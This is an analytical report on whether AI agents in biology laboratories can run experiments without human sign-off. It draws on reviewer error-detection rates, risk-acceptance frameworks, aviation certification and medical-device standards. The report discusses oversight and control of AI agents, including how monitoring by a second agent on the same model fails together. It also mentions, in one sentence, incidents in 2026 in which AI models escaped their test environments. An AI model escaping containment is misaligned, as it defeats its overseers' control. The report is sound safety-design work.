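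None of these experiments used laboratory protocols or biosafety professionals. A laboratory could measure how well its own reviewers catch errors by slipping plans with known errors into their normal work, while blocking those plans from reaching the instruments. The planted errors would have to be rare, or the test would overestimate how well reviewers normally do.

### What the signature is worth

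Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains a serious error and reviewers catch 70% of these flawed plans. The example laboratory's agent would write ten such plans a year. Reviewers would stop seven, and three would reach the instruments. That is 3 in 10,000 runs, so an agent working without sign-off would need a serious-error rate no higher than that to be equally safe. In general, if a share *p* of plans contains a serious error and reviewers catch a share *d* of them, the unsupervised agent's rate must be no higher than *p*(1 − *d*).

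The 70% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Serious errors that reviewers catch | Errors that get through in 10,000 runs | How many times more reliable the agent must become |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 |
| 70% | 3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 |
| 20% | 8 | 1.25 |

The same table implies that a laboratory with careless reviewers could drop sign-off after a small improvement in its agent and remain as safe as before, because those reviewers add very little protection. However, that level of safety may not be high enough.

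The calculation also treats all errors as equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that five of the ten dangerous plans contain an obvious error, such as an impossible volume, and the other five have an error that depends on something outside the plan, such as a mislabelled tube. If reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 45% of the others, they still catch 70% overall. But if the laboratory adds software that catches all the obvious errors first, reviewers will see only the other five dangerous plans and catch 45% of them. They would then stop about two dangerous plans a year instead of seven, even though they are as good at reviewing as before.

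A second signature helps less than it seems to, because two reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss only 9%. The actual share is usually higher, since both read the same plan and the second may see that the first has approved it. Repeated reviews by the same person have a similar problem. If a template contains a bad setting, a reviewer who thought it looked normal the first time will probably think so again.

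A reviewer who works in the laboratory may also know things the agent doesn't, such as that a colleague moved the samples yesterday or that the heating block has been unreliable all week. Studies of people checking code or answers on a screen don't measure the value of such knowledge, so they may underestimate what an experienced biologist would catch. A reviewer in another building who sees only what the agent sees doesn't have this advantage.

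### Lucks, Chen and Cong

Synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether AutoDNA had enough human oversight. In comments to *Nature* quoted by Turner, he said "It's really important to have the human in the loop" and objected that people set up the operation and then can't keep track of it.

This is a good argument for sign-off while nobody knows how often an agent makes serious errors. Even a reviewer who catches half of them gives substantial protection, and the record of rejected plans is useful evidence about the agent. But being in the loop doesn't guarantee that a person can keep track, and the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed the defects despite being in it. If the concern is losing track of what the laboratory is doing, reading about results and unexpected events every day might help more than giving 40 signatures.

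Haibo Chen, a co-author of the AutoDNA paper, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan with explicit steps for human authorisation, and that people would be able to monitor and pause experiments. Chen's position is therefore closer to Lucks's than their exchange first suggests. The evidence on fatigue favours a few well-chosen authorisation steps over constant approval, but Chen, as quoted by Turner, doesn't say which steps those would be. People can pause a faulty experiment only if they notice that something is wrong, so the ability to pause offers little protection against silent errors.

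Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory AI system LabOS, would give agents more freedom. Cong told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that people should set objectives and constraints, interpret results and govern risks, while agents handle routine execution. Cong suggests telling the agent that "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval."

Cong compares this with self-driving cars, where people would choose the destination without always having to drive, and cites a crash rate per mile 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same environment. The analogy is reasonable as a goal, but laboratories don't yet have equivalent evidence. Nobody has a denominator like miles for laboratory runs, or a human rate from the same environment for comparison.

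Cong's rule would reduce the number of approvals and reserve people's attention for unusual cases, which should help with both fatigue and rarity. Its weakness is that many dangerous errors are in the protocol itself. If the protocol says 20 microlitres where it should say 200, the agent can follow the rule perfectly and leave the bacteria alive. When the agent also writes the protocol, the rule hardly restricts it, because it can write any action into the protocol in advance.

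The rule makes much more sense for protocols that people have approved and tested with the same organism and instruments. A new protocol, or an old one with a new organism, would still need a person's approval. Something other than the agent would have to decide whether an action is outside the protocol, since an agent that has misunderstood the protocol may not realise it needs to ask. Cong worries that people may trust AI too much, and points to incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI models escaped their test environments.

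## How can an acceptable error rate be worked out?

If the agent made three serious errors a year without sign-off, the example laboratory would be as safe as it is now with human reviewers, but someone still has to decide whether three is few enough. The laboratory could require the agent to be no worse than people, keep each person's risk below a fixed level, or require the benefits to exceed the expected harm. The acceptable error rates under these standards can differ a thousandfold.

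### No worse than people

Engineers sometimes call this standard GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". *Different Types of Risk Analysis* (2018) explains it as risk no higher than that of an equivalent existing system. For self-driving cars, the usual name is positive risk balance, and according to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) it typically means a lower fatality rate than that of comparable human-driven vehicles. The standard is attractive because society already lives with the existing risk.

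The standard depends on which people the agent has to match. Britain's Law Commissions considered three benchmarks for self-driving vehicles: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident, and the average driver. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is the easiest to beat. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" drivers, and a government consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes keeping that standard. When an earlier government suggested the same benchmark, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, but industry respondents have since objected that nobody has defined one that regulators could measure.

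A laboratory would have the same difficulty. Accident statistics include technicians who take shortcuts, and no one publishes separate figures for careful ones. The comparison should also cover the same kind of work, because an agent that handles only yeast would easily look safer than people whose work includes *Salmonella*. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) notes that EU rules tie the human baseline to the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, while a similar UN regulation does not.

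The best objection is that a lower total can hide a change in who gets hurt. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of automation that reduces deaths in vehicles but increases deaths among cyclists. In a laboratory, robots could spare technicians needle injuries while an agent's disposal errors put more waste collectors at risk.

Automation can also cause kinds of harm that earlier statistics don't include. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes how robotaxis in San Francisco sometimes stopped when they met a situation they couldn't handle. Stopping reduced the risk of a crash but could block emergency crews, and the fire department reported 74 incidents, including 11 around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. A comparison of crash rates would miss most of this. Laboratories also have a more basic problem, because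 nobody knows the human rate of serious errors per run.

### A fixed level of tolerable risk

A fixed limit avoids the need for a human baseline. The most influential example comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which sets it out in full in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). HSE places risks in three regions. It rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, except in unusual circumstances. Broadly acceptable risks are small enough that people would normally ignore them. Tolerable risks fall between the two, and people put up with them to gain something, provided the risks are properly controlled.

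HSE gives these guidelines for a person's risk of death per year:

| Boundary | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The upper limit is stricter for the public because other people impose the risk on them. HSE still relies on the framework, and the risks HSE regulates include the release of a hazardous pathogen from a laboratory.

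The upper limit for workers is very lenient for a laboratory. The consultancy Risktec says it roughly matched the risk in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. The average British employee's risk of dying in a workplace accident was about 1 in 125,000 a year in the late 1990s.

Even when a risk is under the limit, British employers must reduce it further "so far as is reasonably practicable", a duty engineers call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Under a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, an employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.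 Redmill (2013), in *Who applies risk acceptance principles*, stresses that reaching a numerical target does not by itself allow an employer to stop reducing a risk.

Employers can usually meet the duty by following established good practice. If none has been established for a new technology, the employer follows whatever existing practice applies and then compares the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it. A laboratory that wants to drop sign-off would have to make that comparison, because sign-off is a precaution.

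The main objection to fixed limits is that they do not depend on what people gain from the risk. The same limit would apply to an agent developing a vaccine and one improving a hair dye. HSE also acknowledges that such limits often lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, which can make safety needlessly expensive.

### Benefits greater than expected harm

A laboratory could instead compare the total gains from autonomous execution with the expected harm. The argument for this is that caution can also lead to deaths. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* considers the claim that anything slowing automation harms the people who die in the meantime, and calls it perhaps the strongest argument against research on the ethics of automated vehicles. Similarly, if autonomous execution brought forward an effective treatment by a year, the lives saved could easily outweigh an occasional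 laboratory infection.

But dropping sign-off may save the employer money while putting technicians at greater risk. At ten minutes per plan and an assumed £50 an hour, sign-off costs the example laboratory about £83,000 a year. If each exposure cost £10,000 in medical checks and lost work, the laboratory could drop sign-off, allow eight more exposures a year and still save money.

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes how an automated car driving between a large truck and a small car might keep closer to the small car, because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, even though nobody intended to favour them. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts instead from the idea that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed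 to risk. On this view, a good overall outcome is not enough to justify the risk to a particular technician.

Benefits are also easy to exaggerate, as the A-Lab's original count of new compounds showed.

HSE combines these approaches by setting a firm upper limit on risk and comparing costs and benefits below it. A laboratory could sensibly do the same, and use the record of human-run experiments to check that autonomous execution isn't making anyone less safe than before.

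### From tolerated harm to a threshold

Whichever standard the laboratory uses, it can express the result as a number of harms it will tolerate per year. Three quantities then determine how often the agent can make serious errors. If the laboratory does *N* runs a year, the agent makes a serious error in a share *e* of them, and each serious error has a chance *c* of causing harm, the expected number of harms per year is *N* × *e* × *c*. Setting this equal to the tolerated number *H* and rearranging gives the reliability threshold:

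*e* = *H* / (*N* × *c*)

Suppose the example laboratory tolerates one exposure per 100 years, so *H* is 0.01. It does 10,000 runs a year, and a serious error has a 10% chance of exposing someone. The threshold is 0.01 / (10,000 × 0.1), or 1 in 100,000 runs. At that rate, the agent would make one serious error every ten years on average, and one in ten of these errors would expose someone. An exposure could still happen in any year, with a 1% chance each year and about a 63% chance of at least one in a century.

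HSE's limits are for deaths, so using them requires an estimate of how often exposures kill. About one in 36 Canadian exposure incidents led to a confirmed infection, and eight of the 309 infections found by Blacksell and colleagues were fatal. Combining these figures gives roughly one death per 1,400 exposures. This is only a rough guide, because the two sources cover different pathogens and published cases may be unusually severe. If ten workers share the risk equally, the standards compare as follows:

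| Standard | Exposures allowed | Serious errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for workers | 14 a year | 1 in 72 runs |
| Same safety as the agent with sign-off | 1 in 3.3 years | 1 in 3,300 runs |
| Average Canadian licence in 2024 | 1 in 15 years | 1 in 15,000 runs |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in 72 years | 1 in 72,000 runs |
| The example laboratory's choice | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 100,000 runs |

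HSE's upper limit is too weak for laboratories, because few would tolerate an exposure every month, even if almost nobody died. A limit on exposures or infections suits them better than a limit on deaths.

The example laboratory's threshold is about 30 times stricter than one that would only match its current safety with sign-off. If the agent met it, sign-off would also be hard to justify on cost. Sign-off costs £83,000 a year. With ten dangerous plans a year, reviewers who catch 70% of them prevent 0.7 exposures, at about £119,000 each. With an agent that met the threshold, they would prevent only 0.007 exposures a year, at about £12 million each. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so spending £12 million to prevent one exposure, which probably wouldn't infect anyone, looks grossly disproportionate. The case for keeping sign-off is much stronger at £119,000 per exposure.

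### How the inputs change the answer

Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 100,000 |
| Tolerate one exposure per 10 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| Do 100,000 runs a year | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% chance of exposure per serious error | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% chance of exposure per serious error | 1 in 500,000 |

The laboratory chooses how much harm to tolerate and knows how many runs it does. The chance of exposure is the least certain of the three numbers because it depends on cabinets, interlocks and where people are standing. The laboratory could estimate it by having the robots make deliberate mistakes with a harmless fluorescent dye and checking how often the dye reaches someone's gloves or the open bench. It must also avoid counting a barrier twice. If software blocks half of the agent's errors and the trial counts only the rest,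 the laboratory can't use that software again to justify a lower chance of exposure.

A fixed rate per run permits more total harm as the number of runs grows. At 1 in 100,000, the example laboratory would average one exposure per century, but a thousand such laboratories would average ten a year. That may still be better than today, as Canada recorded 71 exposure incidents in 2024 across 1,052 licences. If the agents' runs replaced human work that was more dangerous, total harm could fall. But cheap autonomous runs will probably increase the total amount of work, and HSE points out that a low risk to each person can add up to an unacceptable total. A licence could limit the number of runs or tighten the threshold as volume increases.

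The formula also doesn't account for errors that occur together. The threshold allows 0.1 serious errors a year, so one dangerous setting in a template used for 1,000 runs would cause as many serious errors as the threshold allows in 10,000 years.

### Steps, runs and years

Developers often report how reliably an agent performs a single step, which can make the agent look much safer than it is. If a run has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of a run with no errors is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The example laboratory would have about 1,800 faulty runs a year. If one in a hundred of these contained a serious error, there would be 18 serious errors a year, about 180 times the threshold.

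If the limit for a 20-step run is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious error, the limit for each step is about 1 in 2 million. For a run as long as AutoDNA's demonstration, which had 11,382 hardware steps, the limit per step would be about 1 in 1.1 billion. That is numerically close to the aviation target that Rabanser and colleagues cite, one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but a flight hour and a pipetting step are hardly comparable.

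These conversions assume that steps fail independently. If failures cluster in a few bad runs, more than 82% of runs will be clean, but checking will be less effective. If one agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps and a second agent independently misses 1% of those mistakes, one mistake in 10,000 steps will go undetected. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reports that agents built on the same model often fail together, so multiplying their error rates is invalid.

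### When the worst outcome is an outbreak

The formula works reasonably well when the worst outcome is one sick technician. It breaks down for a pathogen that could spread widely.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 exposures to a particular virus starts an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. Each exposure then causes ten expected deaths through outbreaks, compared with about 0.0007 from the ordinary risk to the exposed worker, so outbreaks account for almost all of the expected harm. If the chance of an outbreak is instead one in a million, expected deaths from outbreaks fall to 0.1 per exposure, which is still about 140 times the ordinary risk.

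No trial could distinguish these two possibilities, because a laboratory with one exposure per century would have an outbreak about once every million years in one case and once every 100 million years in the other. The SARS infections in China in 2004 show that a laboratory accident can start a chain of infections, but a few small clusters are little help in estimating the chance of a very large outbreak.

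Expert estimates don't solve the problem either, because the experts may be wrong, as *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out. Suppose a careful analysis puts the chance of an outbreak at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a mistake and the true figure is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times higher than the analysis suggests, and it depends more on how reliable the analysis is than on the analysis's result.

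HSE's guideline for disasters is that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Both versions of the invented laboratory would easily meet this guideline, even though one causes an expected death every ten years. HSE based the guideline on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and says it applies directly only to major industrial sites. It also recognises that society may reject some hazards because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely. Rabanser and colleagues likewise leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

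It is better to bar the agent from working without sign-off on pathogens that could cause an outbreak. An agent might eventually do this most dangerous work more safely than people, but nobody can currently demonstrate that. The agent could still plan the work for a person to approve, so the restriction gives up only the convenience of skipping sign-off.

The exclusion also has to be physical, because an agent that can reach a freezer containing the virus could take out the wrong tube, or a mislabeled one, while doing permitted work.

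### Who should choose the tolerated level

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) sorts the people affected by a risk into three roles, which can overlap: those exposed to it, those who benefit from it, and those who make the decision. In a company laboratory, the director decides and benefits but may rarely go near the bench. Technicians face the risk and get wages in return. Waste collectors and neighbours face some of the risk, often without benefiting or having a say in the decision. If the director alone sets the tolerated number of exposures, the choice rests with one of the people least likely to be harmed.

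The safety charity RoSPA notes that people exposed to a risk, particularly those who gain nothing from it, may judge precautions differently from the people who create it. It also warns that very risk-averse people can demand wildly disproportionate precautions, which is a problem with giving the exposed group a veto.

Public opinion has influenced British safety rules before. The tolerability framework grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station inquiry, which said in its 1986 report that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", according to HSE. The public sometimes wants more protection than the statistics alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing providers of such activities, with public support, although the historical death rate was low.

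People may find it hard to judge a threshold of 1 in 100,000 runs. In the six workshops that the British government commissioned on self-driving vehicles, participants described safe driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. A laboratory could ask its staff and neighbours the more natural question of how often it is acceptable for someone to need medical treatment because of the agent's mistake. Their answer would help set *H*. Engineers could then measure *c*, and the laboratory could declare *N*.

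The laboratory can choose its own limits for wasted runs and damaged equipment, because it pays for most of the damage. A regulator should set the maximum for exposures after consulting workers and the public, and staff safety representatives should be able to negotiate a stricter limit. The company selling the agent can supply evidence about the agent's error rate, but it shouldn't choose the level of risk that other people have to accept.

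## How does aviation decide that a system is reliable enough?

For every system on board, an airliner manufacturer has to turn a tolerated amount of harm into a limit on failures, as the example laboratory did for its agent. It must then convince a regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the design stays within the limit. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) sets out one accepted method for large aircraft. The circular is guidance rather than law, so manufacturers may propose other methods.

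### The worse the failure, the rarer it must be

Engineers first list the failure conditions, meaning the unsafe states an aircraft could end up in, such as a loss of all hydraulic power. They then put each one in a class according to its effects, and the class determines how often it may happen:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
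| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The FAA does not expect a given catastrophic condition to happen even once in the working lives of all aircraft of one type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. At a rate of one in a billion per flight hour, a particular catastrophic condition would have about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet.

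If a failure matters only during landing, its rate has to meet the limit under landing conditions. Manufacturers can't lower that rate by averaging in hours of cruising. An agent's error rate with *Salmonella* should likewise be calculated only from runs with *Salmonella*.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The number goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly a tenth of these accidents came from the aircraft's systems, and reasoned that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

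Checking that total meant adding up the probabilities of every possible catastrophic failure, which the regulators found impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies separately to each condition that could cause the loss of an aircraft. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet in the example above would have about nine catastrophic accidents in its 90 million hours.

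The regulators assumed 100 conditions for convenience. If they had assumed 1,000, the limit would have been one in 10 billion. The FAA has kept the old values because aircraft approved under them have been acceptably safe in service. It also says that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

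A laboratory could divide its own threshold in the same way. The example laboratory accepts one serious error in 100,000 runs from all causes combined. The invented *Salmonella* protocol had four possible failures in class 3, so if the laboratory ran nothing else, it could allow each one once in 400,000 runs. But an agent that writes new protocols keeps adding possible failures, so the laboratory wouldn't know how many to divide the threshold among.

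### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

Manufacturers may not meet the limit by relying on one extremely reliable part. Engineers must assume that any single component will fail during any flight, however improbable the failure, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. Regulators used this principle in the early years of aviation, and the FAA added numerical probabilities only in 1982.

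The rule protects against mistakes in the probabilities. If an engineer calculates that a valve will fail once in 10 billion hours but has overlooked a kind of corrosion, a second, different valve might still protect the aircraft. The FAA can make an exception for a single failure so physically implausible that any experienced person would rule it out, though a manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to argue for this. It can also accept a single failure that would be catastrophic only in operating or weather conditions that are extremely remote. Separate rules cover certain brake failures and jammed flight controls.

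The FAA also defines a single failure broadly, as any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If a bad reading from one sensor would defeat two computers, their failures count as one. The same applies to a system and its safeguard if one leak could disable both. By this definition, if an agent and a second agent that checks its plans ran on the same language model, their failures would usually count as one. The failures of an agent and a barcode check would also count as one if the agent had written the list of barcodes.

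Some failures are hidden, or "latent". For example, a backup can break without anyone noticing, and the aircraft will keep flying normally until it needs the backup. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanies the circular, tightened the requirements because hidden failures had contributed to accidents. Under earlier rules, the agency could approve an aircraft in which a hidden failure combined with one other failure could be catastrophic.

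Manufacturers must now eliminate hidden failures of this kind where practical, and otherwise limit how long they can last. One accepted way to limit them is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below 1 in 1,000. If a laboratory's gas detector broke unnoticed once every ten years on average, the laboratory would have to test it at least every three and a half days. Many laboratories would find that burdensome, but a detector that can test itself would make it easy.

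### Software gets a level instead of a failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by watching many pumps wear out, but software doesn't wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the first day and causes trouble whenever the inputs trigger it. Testing every combination of inputs would find all such mistakes, but the FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex systems. A manufacturer also couldn't fly a program long enough to measure a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

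Aviation therefore doesn't certify software by measuring its failure rate. It relies on development assurance, which means working in a planned and systematic way to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the stricter the work has to be. The main standard is DO-178C, which dates from 2011 and has five levels:

| Level | Worst failure the software could cause | Objectives to meet | What the tests must cover |
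|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements, but no set share of the code |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program starts a centrifuge if the lid is closed and the load is balanced. At level C, one test with both conditions true is enough, because it executes the instruction to start. Level B also needs a test in which the centrifuge stays off. At level A, the tests must show that each condition affects the result by itself, so one test must have the lid open and the load balanced, and another must have the lid closed and the load unbalanced. For 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, someone other than whoever did the work must check it.

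Engineers also have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They have to remove or justify any code they can't trace to a requirement.

Under DO-178C, a software level does not imply a failure rate, and engineers may not put a failure rate for software into the safety calculation as they would for a pump. The limit for catastrophic failures is 10,000 times stricter than the limit for major ones, but nobody has shown that moving from level C to level A makes software fail 10,000 times less often. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), one of several recent works that hold up aviation's system as a model for AI, is therefore misleading about software when it argues that aviation proves "verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds" are possible for highly complex systems.

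Defenders can point to aviation's safety record, which is good evidence that the whole approach works. But the approach also includes backup systems, trained pilots and the single-failure rule, so it's hard to tell how much of the safety comes from the way engineers write software.

Even a careful process can produce an unsafe system if the requirements are wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The program relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, false readings set off MCAS, which then did what its requirements specified. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

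The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. Instead, a safety analysis may assume that pilots will respond successfully to a warning if the manufacturer has verified that they will notice it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA also says in its circular that crew action should not replace proper system design. A laboratory that relies on human sign-off has less justification for assuming that its reviewers will succeed, because it can test them with planted errors.

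### How regulators treat machine learning

Tracing requirements to code does not work when a program learns its behaviour from data. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a neural network's behaviour comes from its training process and its weights, the numbers it learns, and that a requirements document specifies neither. Developers can't point to the weights that implement a requirement such as "never move live bacteria to an open bench". The paper also argues that networks are not deterministic, but this is less convincing because developers can often make a trained network give the same output for the same input.

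The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in writing rules for AI systems. It sorts them by how much they leave to people (EASA, 2026). At Level 0, AI processes information without any link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, and at Level 2 it takes decisions or actions under human oversight. At Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A laboratory agent that needs sign-off would be at about Level 1 or 2, and removing the sign-off would move it to Level 3.

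EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover only Levels 1 and 2, and only systems that learn from a fixed set of labelled or unlabelled data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA postponed rules for generative AI and for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A laboratory agent working without sign-off would fall outside the proposal both because of its level and because it uses a language model.

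For the systems it does cover, EASA replaces tracing with "learning assurance". Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and show that the system stays accurate and stable throughout them, including in unusual cases. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that statistical testing alone can't satisfy these objectives, because no finite set of tests covers every input. Researchers have used mathematical proof to cover some of what testing misses, for example to verify ten properties of early neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Those networks took only a handful of numbers as input, such as distance and speed, whereas a request to a laboratory agent can be any text.

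EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would also initially restrict how critical an AI system's task can be, and that systems may not learn while in operation. Developers can update a model only offline, through a controlled and documented change. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It argues that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work.

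In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit rules and logic, and Level 3, including operations with no human user present. The formal rules are moving more slowly. Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the rules to particular parts of aviation. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that a joint European and American industry standard was still a draft in early October, with a target date of 31 December.

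The first approvals will probably go to modest systems. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names warnings of a possible runway overrun, followed by the detection of other traffic. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035, and none until 2050 for Level 3 systems that people cannot override. Aviation regulators therefore have not yet approved anything like an unsupervised laboratory agent.

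### What laboratories can borrow

A laboratory could easily adopt aviation's severity classes, and it could also copy the ratio between their error limits. If class 3 errors have a limit of 1 in 100,000 runs, aviation's factor of 100 would give class 4 errors a limit of 1 in 10 million, or one every 1,000 years at the example laboratory. The factor is a convention, and a laboratory that worked with more dangerous organisms might want a larger one.

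The single-failure rule is more valuable because a laboratory can apply it without knowing how reliable its agent is. The laboratory assumes that the agent will sooner or later send live *Salmonella* to the open bench, then checks whether anything else would stop the bacteria from reaching someone. If nothing would, the agent shouldn't do that work without sign-off, however well it has performed in trials.

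EASA's approach to AI tools that engineers use on the ground also fits laboratories well. EASA suggests that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs approval in proportion to the risk. Removing human sign-off moves a laboratory agent from the first situation towards the second. Even with sign-off, the agent may not have been fully in the first situation, because reviewers who miss 30% of serious errors don't fully verify its output.

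Engineers can trace requirements to every line of the ordinary software around a language model, though not to the model itself. For example, a program that keeps a plate in the safety cabinet until a temperature probe confirms the heating step could be short enough to trace and test completely. Engineers could develop that program to aviation's standards even if the agent that plans the run could never meet them.

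Laboratories mostly lack a shared accident record like aviation's. The British regulators could start from one severe accident per million flight hours because they had reasonable estimates of both accidents and hours flown, whereas nobody knows how many serious errors people make per laboratory run. Independent investigations also inform aviation's rules, sometimes slowly. The FAA's 2024 rule responds to four recommendations, two of them from 1999, by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents.

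For major failures, the FAA also usually accepts satisfactory service history from similar equipment as evidence, provided the manufacturer explains any differences and why the history applies. A laboratory buying an agent that 50 others already use could make the same argument, but only if those laboratories had counted their runs, recorded the errors and agreed to share both.

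## How are medical devices and regulated laboratories validated?

Manufacturers set risk limits for each medical device, usually by following ISO 14971, the international standard for managing these risks. No single failure rate applies to every device, whereas aviation regulators apply the same limits to every large aircraft. Doctors accept risks from a defibrillator that they would never accept from a thermometer, because a defibrillator can save someone whose heart has stopped.

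### Risk management for a single device

Under the 2019 edition of ISO 14971, a manufacturer of insulin pumps, for example, plans how it will manage risk and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard requires objective criteria but doesn't prescribe the levels. The manufacturer then describes the pump's intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee, and lists the hazards, such as an insulin overdose, which can cause seizures or death.

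The manufacturer then estimates each risk by combining the severity of the harm with its probability. Suppose a pump gives a large overdose once in 10,000 years of use, and one in 20 of these overdoses seriously harms the patient. That is one serious injury in 200,000 years of use. The example laboratory's threshold is likewise a rate of serious errors multiplied by the chance that each one causes harm.

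If the risk exceeds the criteria, the manufacturer has to reduce it. The standard ranks a safer design first, such as a motor too slow to deliver a fatal dose quickly, then protective measures, such as a separate sensor that stops the pump, and finally warnings and training. The manufacturer also has to check that each measure works and creates no new hazard. For example, a sensor that stops the pump too readily could leave a patient without insulin.

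Some risk always remains. If it exceeds the criteria and the manufacturer can't practicably reduce it further, the manufacturer may gather evidence on whether the medical benefits outweigh the risk. If the benefits don't outweigh it, the manufacturer has to change the pump, narrow its intended use or abandon it. The manufacturer then judges all the remaining risks together. Once the pump is on sale, the manufacturer collects reports of problems and updates the analysis.

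A laboratory could follow most of these steps for an agent. Human sign-off resembles the lowest-ranked controls, because it works only if a person notices the problem. Weighing benefits against risk applies less well to laboratories. A patient with an insulin pump both takes the risk and gets the benefit, but in a laboratory the risk and the benefit often fall to different people.

### Grading software by possible harm

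IEC 62304, the companion standard for medical device software, has three classes, which depend on the harm the software could contribute to:

| Class | Worst outcome | Main engineering work |
|---|---|---|
| A | No harm, or a risk that outside safeguards keep acceptable | Written requirements and tests of the whole system |
| B | An injury that is not serious | Also a documented architecture, and tests of the parts and how they fit together |
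| C | Death or serious injury | Also a detailed design for every part |

When engineers assign software to a safety class, they must assume that the software will fail, and they may count only safeguards outside the software. They therefore don't have to estimate how often it will fail. As in aviation, more dangerous software must meet stricter requirements, but no class corresponds to a failure rate.

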